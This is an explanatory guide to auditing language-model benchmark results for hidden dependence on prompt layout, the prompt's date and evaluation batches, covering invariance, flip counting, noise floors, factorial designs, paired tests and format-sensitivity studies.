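# Auditing model outputs for hidden dependence on prompt format, date or evaluation batch

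## What hidden dependence is and how it enters an evaluation

An evaluation of a language model gives the model a set of questions and scores its answers. The score should depend on target factors, the things the evaluator wants to measure, such as the question or the model under test. It can also depend on non-target factors, such as the punctuation between answer options, a date in the prompt, or the other requests a server is processing at the same moment. Hidden dependence is a change in the distribution of a model's outputs caused by a non-target factor that the evaluator did not set, log or report. An audit compares outputs across different values of such a factor to determine whether any difference is large enough to matter.

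The date in a prompt can change how models rank on a benchmark. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and professional subjects, changing only the date in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message. With 26 June 2024 in the prompt, Qwen3-Next (80B) came first, followed by GPT-OSS (120B), GPT-OSS (20B), Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 (70B). With 27 June, GPT-OSS (120B) came first, Qwen3-Next dropped to second, and Llama 3.1 rose from fifth to third. Some of these models were only released in 2025, so the runs can't have taken place on the dates in the prompt.

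### From the question file to the score

An MMLU item is stored as a question, four options and the letter of the correct option. The evaluation software, or harness, lays this out as text. Prompt format enters the evaluation at this step, because someone has to choose whether to write "A." or "(A)", whether to use line breaks or spaces, and whether the last line should read "Answer:".

Next, the chat template, a small program shipped with the model, wraps each message in the markers the model saw during training, and it may add text of its own. In an example from Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1, a user asks for the capital of France and the developer's system text is one line about being a helpful assistant, but the prompt that reaches the model also has lines giving the knowledge cut-off and today's date. In *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, the Hugging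 Face user yuchenlin noticed these lines by rendering a prompt with the template files from before and after an update.

Providers can add hidden text too. Qwen3's default template contains no date, but the model correctly said what day it was when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked it through the provider OpenRouter, with an empty system prompt and no internet access. The rendered prompt is the exact text after all these additions, and the evaluator usually cannot see it on a hosted service.

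Why should a stray line matter to a question about chemistry? Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, write the full input as one string:

s = concat(r, k, p, x, options)

Here r is the system instruction, k is the surrounding context, p is the prompt, x is the item, and the options are the permitted labels. The model computes its answer from all of s, including the date line and the separators. At best, it has learned to give these little weight.

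The server then processes the rendered prompt, usually together with other people's requests. Different company can change how the hardware groups its sums, and so the rounding of the results. For each token t (a word or fragment of a word) the model produces a raw score ℓ(t), and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(t | s) = exp(ℓ(t)/T) / Σ exp(ℓ(u)/T), summing over every token u in the vocabulary

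T is the temperature, and lowering it concentrates more of the probability on the top-scoring token. The decoder picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats, so a different token early on changes the input to every later step.

The harness then has to find the answer. It may compare the probabilities of the four letters, or it may let the model write freely and search the output for a pattern such as "The answer is B". This step can affect the score more than the others. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, reports that changing only the extraction filter moved one model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0.232 to 0.566, even though the model's output was identical. This is one model on one task, but it shows that format can affect both what the model writes and whether the harness extracts the answer from it.

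Essays and other open answers have no letter to extract, so they are usually graded by a second model, called a judge. The judge has its own rendered prompt, server, decoder and extraction rule, so format, date and batch can affect the results again at this stage. Camuffo and colleagues, who study models as labellers of business texts, found that wording, context and choice of model could shift the labels by 12 to 85 percentage points. Switching models is a substantial change, so the top of that range should not be read as the effect of layout. The harness then averages the marks into a score, and the reader can no longer see where any of the variation came from.

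### Invariance

The property an audit tests has a short definition. Write x for the input that should matter, z for the setting of a non-target factor, and Y for the output. The evaluation is invariant to that factor if

P(Y | x, z) = P(Y | x, z′)

for every input x and all permitted settings z and z′. In words: with the question held fixed, each possible output has the same probability whichever setting applies.

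The evaluator has to specify beforehand which dependences are permitted. Today's date matters to a question about someone's age but not to one about the boiling point of water. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore had GPT-OSS (120B) check every question for dependence on time, and it flagged none. The evaluator also has to distinguish layout changes that leave the question intact, such as replacing a colon with a dash, from changes that alter it, such as deleting an answer option.

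Y also needs a definition, and it can be the full text, the extracted letter or the right-or-wrong mark. If the distribution of full texts is invariant, so is the distribution of anything a fixed rule computes from them. The reverse does not hold, because the wording can change without changing the extracted letters.

The claim is about distributions because a model that samples its tokens gives varying outputs even when nothing changes. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case with four candidate tokens whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Two independent draws agree with probability 0.637² + 0.202² + 0.142² + 0.019², or about 0.47, so two runs of the same prompt pick different tokens more than half the time. If an auditor changes the date between two such runs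 and sees a different token, that difference alone doesn't show that the date affected the output.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw but can leave hidden dependence in place. The sampling formula is undefined at T = 0, so software takes the highest-scoring token instead. Hydari and Iqbal advise reading the setting as meaning only this. The scores still depend on the whole rendered prompt, and on a shared server they can depend slightly on neighbouring requests. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny shift in the scores can change which one is chosen. With everything else fixed, temperature 0 leaves only one possible output, and invariance becomes the seemingly stricter requirement that this output be the same for every permitted z.

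Much of the literature calls all of this "non-determinism". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use the word but point out that a standard model is a deterministic function when the entire configuration is identical, and their own repeated runs at a fixed date gave identical outputs. They suggest "non-reproducibility" as the better term. It fits because the problem is usually that an evaluator cannot keep the configuration fixed or does not know what was in it.

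### Two dates and three batches

"Date" can mean the date written in the prompt or the day of the run. These often match, because a template may read the computer's clock. In *Way to disable date-dependent formatting in `chat_template`?*, chrisjcundy asked for a way to turn this off. But the two dates can differ, because the Llama template falls back on 26 July 2024 when the software around it provides no clock function. A participant in the Hugging Face thread *Apply chat template function strange behaviour* was still getting that date in November.

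What an experiment can prove depends on whether the researcher or the provider inserts the date. For open models, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues wrote the date into the prompt themselves, so they could vary it independently of the actual date. For GPT-5.1, whose provider inserts the date, they had to run the tests on seven successive days in December 2025. Accuracy varied by up to 4%, and because two runs on each day gave identical scores, they attribute the variation to the date in the prompt. The identical scores make sampling noise an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out a change the provider made overnight, which would affect both runs the next day.

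The word "batch" is more ambiguous because it has three meanings. Suppose a team runs 1,000 questions on a Monday and has a judge grade the answers ten at a time.

- The 1,000 outputs, produced and scored together, form an evaluation batch. They share whatever was particular to that Monday's run, including the software version and the judge.
- The ten answers in one grading prompt form a prompt batch. Each is part of the text the judge reads while grading the other nine, so a brilliant neighbour can make a decent answer look poor.
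- The server may process one of those prompts together with 31 requests from strangers. Those 32 requests form a compute batch. None of them appears in another's text, and any influence runs through the arithmetic.

A team can choose the size of its prompt batches and record its evaluation batches, but on a hosted service it normally can't control compute batches and has no record of them.

### Counting what changed

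Accuracy is a poor detector of all this, as an invented test of ten items shows.

| Item | Correct answer | Prompt dated 26 June | Prompt dated 27 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | none |
| 2 | A | A | A | none |
| 3 | D | D | D | none |
| 4 | C | C | C | none |
| 5 | A | A | D | right to wrong |
| 6 | B | B | C | right to wrong |
| 7 | C | A | C | wrong to right |
| 8 | D | B | D | wrong to right |
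| 9 | A | C | C | none |
| 10 | B | D | D | none |

The score is 6 out of 10 on both dates, but four answers changed. Churn is the share of items that switch between correct and incorrect, which is 0.4 here. The flip rate is the share of items whose decision changes at all, so it can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. It is also 0.4 here. If item 10 had also changed from D to A, both wrong, the flip rate would be 0.5 and churn would still be 0.4.

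Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, drew attention to this cancellation in models compressed by storing their weights with fewer bits to save memory. Compression is a deliberate change rather than a hidden factor, but the changed answers are counted the same way. Their term "flips" means the same as churn, since it covers only changes between correct and incorrect answers. Including changes from one wrong answer to another raised their counts by 43% on MMLU.

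Gains and losses tend to balance because answers change mostly where the top two options have similar probabilities, and wrong answers are more often close calls. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 (70B), 5.0% of the original model's correct MMLU answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its incorrect ones. If the original model's accuracy was 60%, about 57% of the changed wrong answers would have to become correct for gains and losses to cancel exactly, well above the one in three expected by chance. That is plausible if the right answer was often the model's second choice.

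Models with equal scores often give different answers. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The accuracies were identical in 145 of them, and in 128 of those the two models got different items right.

An auditor can also count flips when a system only chooses between answers, without knowing which answer is better. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied reward models, which score candidate answers so that another process can pick the better one. Compressing one such model reversed its preference on 119 of 2,985 pairs. Sixty reversals were for the worse and 59 for the better, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

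How to interpret four flips in ten depends on how many items flip when the same evaluation is rerun unchanged. The difference between such reruns is the noise floor. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption of no effect, which in an audit is normally invariance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. If identical reruns flip 10% of items, independently of one another, four or more flips in ten would occur about 1.3% of the time, so seeing four is decent evidence against invariance. If they flip 30%, four or more would occur about 35% of the time, so seeing four is unremarkable.

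A p-value is evidence only about the null hypothesis being tested. Shewale and colleagues report that 119 of the model's decisions changed, 60 in one direction and 59 in the other, with p = 1.00 under the null hypothesis that harmful and helpful flips are equally likely. The test found no sign that the flips favored either direction, but it did not test whether the model's decisions changed.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If each right-to-wrong change in the ten-item test is scored as −1, each wrong-to-right change as +1 and every other item as 0, the mean is 0 and the variance is 4/10, which equals the churn. Singh uses this identity to calculate how many items a comparison needs, because high churn makes a small difference in accuracy hard to measure precisely, even when the net change is zero.

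Analysts treat a factor as a random effect when its observed levels represent a larger population and they want to know how much those levels vary. With dates, for example, they want to know how much a score might change with the date used in the next run, rather than the effect of 27 June in particular. Singh treats the random draws of sample text that some compression methods require as a random effect, because an error margin computed from one draw leaves out the variation between draws.

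When outputs have no letter or mark to compare, an audit can use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that similar texts get nearby lists. The audit then measures distances between the lists instead of counting flips.

### No ground-truth model

An audit for hidden dependence lacks ground truth, even on a benchmark with an answer key, such as MMLU. The key gives the correct letter for each item, but not the probability with which a particular model would choose each letter if no unwanted influence were at work. Nobody knows that distribution, and it can't be measured directly because every prompt has some layout and every request runs in some compute batch, even if it is a batch of one. Deleting the date just produces another prompt, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that accuracy without a date fell inside the range they had already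 seen across the dates of 2024. An audit can therefore show that two conditions differ, and by how much, but it can't identify either as undistorted.

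## Designing a comparison that can separate the factors

Because an auditor has no undistorted condition to compare against, the evidence has to come from two conditions that differ in one known respect. Ordinary evaluations often differ in several. Suppose a team runs model A on Monday with template 1 and model B on Tuesday with template 2, and B scores 3 points higher. Let M be the effect of switching from A to B, T the effect of switching from template 1 to template 2, and D the effect of running on Tuesday instead of Monday. If the effects simply add up, then

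M + T + D = 3

and the team knows nothing more. B could be 3 points better than A. It could also be 1 point better, with the new template adding 3 points and Tuesday taking 1 away. More questions would only give a more precise value for the sum. This is confounding: the factors changed together, so nobody can separate their effects.

The classic example of confounded batches comes from genomics. Researchers reported that 1,097 of 4,197 genes differed in activity between people of European and Asian descent. Critics then noticed that samples from the two populations had mostly been processed on different dates. Comparing samples from two dates within one population turned up even more differences. A blood test for ovarian cancer had the same flaw, because the day of processing varied with the diagnosis, and the US Food and Drug Administration blocked its use pending further validation. By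 2010, the advice to biologists was to spread the groups they compare equally across laboratories and processing days.

### Crossing the factors

The same advice repairs the team's evaluation. In a crossed design, both models run with both templates on both days, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. These are invented scores:

| Model | Template | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 70 | 69 |
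| A | 2 | 71 | 70 |
| B | 1 | 69 | 68 |
| B | 2 | 74 | 73 |

The original comparison used only the top left score, 70, and the bottom right score, 73. With all eight scores, the team can estimate the effect of each factor by averaging over the other two. Model B averages 71 and model A 70, so M = 1. Template 2 averages 72 and template 1 averages 69, so T = 3. Tuesday averages 70 and Monday 71, so D = −1. Every run contributes to all three estimates. Changing one factor at a time from a shared baseline would take sixteen runs to average as many scores on each side of each comparison.

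The table also shows an interaction that the averages hide. A beats B by 1 point with template 1 but loses by 3 with template 2. "B leads by 1 point" is correct as an average over these two templates but wrong for anyone who uses template 1.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) tested GPT-4.1 as a judge using a 2 × 2 × 2 design. GPT-4.1 compared two models' stored answers to 500 prompts under every combination of two sets of criteria, two output formats and two task descriptions. A crossed design cannot separate changes that the experimenter has bundled into one factor. Under the original criteria, the shorter output format removed the judge's visible reasoning along with the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors. Yorke therefore treats the effect of switching formats under those criteria as the combined effect of these changes.

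### Four cells instead of eight

Runs cost money, so a team might keep only half the cells. It can code the first level of each factor as −1 and the second as +1, then keep the cells where the day's code equals the product of the model's and template's codes. This leaves A with template 1 on Tuesday (69), A with template 2 on Monday (71), B with template 1 on Monday (69) and B with template 2 on Tuesday (73). Each level of each factor still appears twice.

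From these four cells the team gets M = 1 and T = 3, both correct. The day estimate is (69 + 73)/2 − (71 + 69)/2 = +1, so Tuesday seems to help although it lowers the result by a point. The rule for choosing cells made the day's column identical to the product of the other two, so the day's estimate also contains the model-by-template interaction. That interaction is half the difference between B's lead under template 2 and its lead under template 1, or (3 − (−1))/2 = 2. Adding it to the true day effect gives −1 + 2 = +1. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a handbook page from NIST, the US standards institute, describes this as a drawback of fractional designs.

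The model effect likewise contains the template-by-day interaction, and the template effect contains the model-by-day interaction. These estimates came out right only because both interactions are zero in the invented data. According to course notes from the University of South Carolina, one way to use such a design is to assume that interactions are unimportant, but a wrong assumption can produce a main effect that isn't there. The assumption is risky in this kind of audit because model and date can interact, as they did when models changed places on MMLU after a one-day change in the prompt's date.

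A team that suspects its result can run the missing half. The other four cells give a day effect of −3, and averaging this with +1 recovers the correct −1. *Generators and defining relationships* explains that the two halves together restore the full design. NIST also describes a smaller repair for an eight-run design with four factors, in which four well-chosen extra runs separate one factor's interactions from the effects they were confounded with. But these repairs require the team to return to a level it has already used, which is possible for a template but not for a past date.

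Running only a fraction of the possible combinations becomes safer as factors are added, as long as the fraction isn't too small. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tests five training choices with 16 of the 32 possible combinations. In that design, individual effects and two-way interactions are separate from one another and mix only with interactions of three or more factors. A floor-wax experiment that Rocke (2025) uses as a teaching example in *Fractional Factorial Designs* also had five factors but ran only eight combinations, so each factor's individual effect was mixed with at least one two-way interaction.

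### From the list of factors to the runs

The auditor first lists everything that could differ between two runs: the model version, template, date, system text, decoding settings, prompt batch size, extraction rule, judge and day. The auditor then decides which factors to vary, which to fix and which can only be recorded. A factor missing from the list may still change along with a listed one.

Next, the auditor saves the rendered prompt for every request, or as much of it as the provider reveals. Two runs that use the same question file may send different text, and without the saved prompts the auditor can't trust the condition labels.

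The auditor then holds constant as many factors as possible. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) chose 150 test items in advance and stored a hash of the list, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters an entry. They also logged the model name the provider returned with each call and set the experiment to stop if that name changed. Holding a factor constant makes the comparison cleaner but narrows what it covers. Yorke completed the main runs on a single day with a pinned model version, so a change between days can't explain the differences. However, the results also can't show how the judge would behave in another month.

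Each remaining factor needs a set of levels. For prompt templates, two levels are enough to find out whether the choice of template matters, provided both resemble templates people actually use. Estimating how much outputs vary across templates in general requires more levels, because it involves estimating a variance component.

The order of the runs matters too. If all the template 1 requests go out in the morning and all the template 2 requests in the afternoon, any change on the server at noon will look like a template effect. The auditor can avoid this by interleaving the requests, sending each question under both templates close together in time and tossing a coin to decide which goes first. Randomising the order also tends to balance factors that nobody thought to list.

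Replication means repeating the whole run, since a longer test doesn't show how much one run differs from the next. Camuffo and colleagues separately set the number of prompt wordings, samples per wording and models, because each captures a different kind of variation.

Last, the auditor writes down what will count as a finding before seeing any results. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of whether the order of answer options affects a decision model, required both p below 0.01 and a difference of at least 5 points. The p-value threshold limits findings due to chance, and the minimum size excludes trivial differences that become statistically significant in a large test. The study tested ten gaps without correcting for the number of tests. If the tests were independent and no gap was real, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.01 would still be about 10%, so the size requirement was also useful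 protection against false positives.

### Reruns with nothing changed

Auditors can measure the noise floor by repeating a condition exactly. When Yorke reran the judge's default setup at temperature 0, the overall score moved by about a point, but the verdict (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts. Between the first two runs, judgments shifted toward one model on 56 prompts and toward the other on 49, so most of the shifts canceled out in the overall score.

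Each condition needs its own reruns. The setups that asked for reasoning changed 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes on a rerun, while those that asked for a bare verdict changed only 2.0% to 7.0%. Yorke therefore subtracts the average of the two floors:

excess = share changed between setups − average share changed within each setup

Switching to criteria that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes. The two setups' own floors were 21.2% and 19.3%, so the excess over their average was about 6.7 percentage points, and most of the changes would have happened without the switch. Yorke acknowledges that a setup that is simply more consistent than the default also shows an excess, even if it favors the same answers on average.

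The floor and the effect also have to be on the same scale. Chen and colleagues tested three models on tasks that require a correctly formed function call, and report that harmless rewordings produced a spread 11 to 58 times larger than reruns did. But their rerun figure is the spread in the difference between whole-test scores, while their rewording figure is the spread across individual items, which is naturally much larger. If items flip independently, dividing the rewording figure by √150 puts both on the scale of a 150-item test. The ratio then falls to about 5 for Llama 3.1 (8B), which still looks like a clear effect of wording, but to about 1.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.9 for Llama 3.3 (70B), which do not.

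Two runs give a weak estimate of the noise floor. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 221 of 4,116 results (5.37%) flipped between two runs, but a temporary server problem during one run would look the same as ordinary noise spread over both. Several reruns at different times would help to tell them apart.

When each condition is run several times, pairing the runs to compare them can mislead, because run 1 of one condition has no natural partner in the other. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), pairing runs by their order gave five identical differences of 2.86 percentage points, as if there were no noise. Other pairings of the same runs gave differences with a spread of up to 5.71 points.

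### Planted changes

Reruns show how much results differ when nothing has changed, but not whether the audit would detect a real effect. To test this, the auditor introduces a change of known size and checks whether the analysis detects it. In a template audit, this could mean deleting the correct option from 3% of the questions in one condition. If the audit misses that change, its failure to find a template effect of similar size is weak evidence that there is none.

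*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) plants known amounts of contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, by mixing known fractions of training texts into its test sets. Auditors can also plant faults to check their own software. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) includes such a check, and a separate reconciliation of its records exposed a bug in the program that reads model outputs.

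*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) looks for contamination by comparing a model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on fresh rewrites. Its strict rule for claiming contamination caught a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits. A negative result under that rule is therefore almost no evidence against a ten-point effect, which is why the paper also reports intervals.

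They also trained four models on some of the test questions. Accuracy on those questions rose by 25 points with the original wording and by 19 points with rewrites the models had never seen. Comparing the two wordings could detect only the 6-point difference, because training raised both scores by the other 19 points, and a larger test wouldn't change that. Similarly, a template audit that compares two templates containing today's date can't reveal an effect of the date that is the same for both.

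### Testing paired answers

Suppose the team now runs the same 1,000 questions under both templates, and 66 marks differ. With template 2, 43 answers go from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, so accuracy rises by (43 − 23)/1,000, or 2 points. McNemar's test uses only the 66 changes. If the template has no effect, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the gap between gains and losses has a standard deviation of √66. So

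z = (43 − 23)/√(43 + 23) = 20/√66 = 2.46

which corresponds to p ≈ 0.014. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious version, χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), where b and c are the two counts. Here it gives 19²/66 = 5.47 and p ≈ 0.019. When few answers change, an exact calculation is better, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, switches to one below 25 changes. With 8 gains and 1 loss, an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), the exact p is 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹, or 0.039.

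An unpaired test would miss the same 2-point gain. It treats the results as two unrelated sets of 1,000 questions, so at about 70% accuracy the standard error is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or 2.05 points, and z is only 0.98. Most of that error comes from differences in difficulty between questions, which don't matter when both templates are tested on the same questions. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) gives this as the reason the paired test is more powerful. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) adds that the gain in power from pairing is large when the two models tend to succeed on the same questions. One model tested with two templates should usually meet that condition.

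If the 66 changes had split 33 to 33, z would be 0. A test of direction misses changes that split about evenly, as with the compressed reward model's 60 and 59 reversals, so the auditor also has to compare the total of 66 with the noise floor. If reruns usually change 20 of the 1,000 marks, chance would move that count by only about 4 or 5 either way, so 66 would be strong evidence of an effect, but it would be no evidence if reruns usually change 60.

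McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent. If template 2 ran while the server was having problems, dozens of answers may have changed for the same reason, but the test counts each change as separate evidence. A small p-value then shows that the two runs differed, but not that the templates caused the difference.

### A trial with its endpoints fixed in advance

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, shows how to separate the factors in a study of prompt format. Panossian tested whether adding labels to a theory made the programs that GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 built from it behave more alike. Each model translated five short psychological theories into small programs. One format gave the theory in connected sentences, and the other put the same statements under labels such as HOLD FIXED and REQUIRED DIRECTION.

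The study made 320 calls in 16 blocks. Each block had two slots, one for each format, with ten calls per slot (two models times five theories). A random bit for each block decided which slot got which format. The bits came from a public randomness service after Panossian had sealed and timestamped the plan, so he could not have picked a convenient assignment. All 320 requests went out in just over eight minutes, and no measured quantity had a correlation above 0.06 with sending order. Panossian also retrieved the provider's record of each request to check it against the text sent.

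One main endpoint was the reduction in the distance d between the two models' programs, measured by how differently they responded to the same inputs:

reduction = 2(d_prose − d_labels)/(d_prose + d_labels)

The plan required an average reduction of at least 0.15, equivalent to about 14% less distance in a single block, with p ≤ 0.05. Three negative controls repeated parts of the analysis with essential information removed. One mismatched the two programs' responses, so any apparent agreement that remained could not reflect real similarity.

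To calculate the p-value, Panossian swapped the format labels within blocks in all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible ways and counted how often the average was at least as large as the observed one. This permutation test follows the actual randomisation. Its sample size is 16, the number of coin tosses. The 320 calls make each block's result more precise but don't increase the sample size.

When the inputs changed one at a time, the labels had no detectable effect. When two changed together, the reduction was 0.517 (p = 0.001). But the plan also required the result to hold after converting the responses to ranks, and the reduction was then only 0.069, so the verdict was "not supported". Without the plan, a researcher could easily have published the 0.517 and left out the rank result.

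The verdict is still weak evidence that format made no difference, because support required all 108 criteria to pass. Panossian also acknowledges that he planted no change, so nobody knows how large an effect the study could have missed.

### Working from existing logs

Many teams have months of evaluation logs and would rather analyze those than pay for new runs, but nobody assigned the conditions in those logs at random. A team may have adopted template 2 in the week it received a new model, or used it mainly for harder questions.

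The auditor first counts the runs in each combination of factors. If template 2 never appears with the old model, no calculation can separate the template's effect from the model's. If some runs overlap, the auditor can compare templates within the same model and week, although an unrecorded factor may still explain any difference. Methods for removing batch effects afterward also need this overlap.

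An auditor can also check whether the inputs alone reveal the condition. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* tests whether texts a model trained on can be distinguished from texts it didn't train on, without using the model. In one set of six audits, the two groups came from different collections and all six failed this check, so any difference in the model's behavior could have come from the texts themselves. Similarly, if an auditor can guess from a question which template it received, any difference in behavior between templates could have come from the questions.

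An auditor can still establish from logs and code that a fault exists. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, records every failure found by inspection but estimates the effect on scores only where the evaluation allows a meaningful comparison. An auditor who finds two templates mixed in old logs can report that immediately, but measuring the effect on scores usually requires a new run in which the auditor assigns the templates.

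## Testing for dependence on prompt format

An auditor running a new comparison of templates first needs templates that differ only in layout. Ordinary templates often also differ in other ways, such as whether they ask for reasoning.

### Building equivalent formats

A small grammar can generate suitable formats automatically. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote one for FormatSpread, a tool that estimates how far accuracy can move with layout alone. Their basic unit is a field, which has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Joining fields produces a full format, such as "Passage: (text) || Answer: (text)". The grammar can then change these parts:

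| Part | One choice | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after the descriptor | Answer: | Answer - |
| Casing of the descriptor | Answer | ANSWER, answer |
| Text between fields | a line break | a comma, two vertical bars |
| Numbering of options | A, B, C | 1, 2, 3 or I, II, III |
| Wrapper around the number | (A) | A. or [A] |

Two formats count as equivalent only if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, so the grammar never replaces "Passage" with "Text". Further rules exclude layouts that few people would write, such as a line break after "Input:" when everything else is on one line. If the option labels change from A and B to I and II, any instruction that mentions A and B changes too. The worked examples in the prompt and their order stay fixed.

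Changing option labels requires more care than changing colons, because it also changes the answer the model has to give. If the correct reply goes from "B" to "II", for example, the scorer has to accept the new label. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that switching from "A:" to "(1)" completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. An auditor can test labels, but should treat them as a separate factor from spacing and casing.

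Before running the test, the auditor can strip the layout from each rendered prompt and confirm that the same text remains. Changes to the wording also need human review. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested typos, split words and paraphrases along with layout changes. They had a model check 100 examples of each type of change on each benchmark, and three experts labelled further samples of the riskiest types. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the changed prompt kept all the information needed to answer. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) reworded prompts by translating them through several languages and back, which changes much more than layout.

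### How FormatSpread searches

Testing 320 formats on 2,500 questions would take 800,000 model calls. FormatSpread makes fewer calls by using Thompson sampling to focus on the formats most likely to be the best or the worst.

The search starts with a guess about each format's accuracy, expressed as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1. If the original format scores 75%, every format starts at Beta(15, 5), which has a mean of 15/20, or 0.75. In each round, the program draws a random value from every format's distribution, picks the format with the highest draw and runs it on, say, 20 new questions. If the model gets 12 right and 8 wrong, that format's distribution becomes Beta(27, 13), with a mean of 0.675. The format is now less likely to win the next round, so the budget shifts to more promising ones. After half the budget, the program looks for the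 worst format in the same way, picking the lowest draw each time and reusing the results it already has. It then reports

spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

With 40,000 calls, 5% of the full cost, the estimate came within 2 points of the true spread.

Sclar and colleagues first tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median spread was 7.5 points. The paper is best known for its maximum spread of 76 points, for Llama 2 (13B), but a wider search over 320 formats found a spread of 87.6 points on one task for a compressed version of Llama 2 (70B). The median spread was 17.1 points for that model and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, which had a maximum of 56.2.

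Using one good format for every model doesn't solve the problem. When one format beat another on one model, it also won on a second only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Making small changes to a format isn't a reliable way to reach a good one either. Sclar and colleagues tested sequences of three formats, each a small change from the last, and accuracy rose or fell steadily in about a third of them, as would happen if the formats were ordered at random.

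Newer models are still sensitive to the form of a prompt, but the strongest ones are less sensitive to layout alone. For each group of prompt changes, Romanou and colleagues report the average drop from the clean prompt to the worst variant across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Padding means adding spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt.

| Model | Padding | Typos and other word-level changes | Paraphrases |
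|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.8 | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 5.4 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 6.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 21.6 | 9.4 | 0.0 |

These averages aren't directly comparable to the 76 points, which was the worst result on any task. They also come from prompts without worked examples, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Reasoning may not help much, though. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned before answering, its average drop under three damaging word-level changes shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

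### Spread and the number of formats

The spread in accuracy, meaning the maximum minus the minimum, can't shrink as an auditor adds formats, because a new format either falls inside the existing range or extends it. If accuracy across formats follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected spread is about 3.1σ for 10 formats, 3.7σ for 20 and 5.8σ for 320. If σ is 4 points, those spreads are about 12, 15 and 23 points for the same model on the same task. Real accuracies don't follow a bell curve exactly, but Sclar and colleagues saw the same growth. They estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17% of tasks.

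Some spread between the highest and lowest scores would appear even if all formats were equally good in the long run. If any two formats receive different marks on 10% of questions, with the gains and losses falling at random, the difference between their scores on 1,000 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.10/1,000), or 1 point. Each score then varies by about 0.7 points around the shared average, and the expected spread is 2.2 points for 10 formats and 4.1 for 320. A spread is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports the number of formats and questions.

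Neither the mean nor the standard deviation across formats grows in this way. Multi-prompt evaluation scores each model under many versions of the prompt and takes the mean. If the standard deviation is 4 points, the mean over ten randomly chosen formats has a standard error of 4/√10, or about 1.3 points, compared with 4 points for a single format. The best-known study of this kind is by Mizrahi and colleagues (2024), who covered 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million instances. According to Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), they found that paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking as well as their scores.

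Which score to report depends on the purpose. A company that will use one fixed template needs the score for that template, as Sclar and colleagues acknowledge. A leaderboard meant to rank models in general needs an average over many templates. Developers of a product that accepts whatever users type should probably also report something close to the worst case.

### Changing one separator

Many benchmarks show the model a few solved questions before the one it has to answer. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating these examples. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, comma, hash and question mark.

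| Model | Best on MMLU | Worst on MMLU | Gap on MMLU | Gap on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (&) | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 65.0 (!) | 41.5 (#) | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) | 29.4 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 80.2 | 64.2 | 16.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (@) | 33.0 (?) | 45.6 | not reported |

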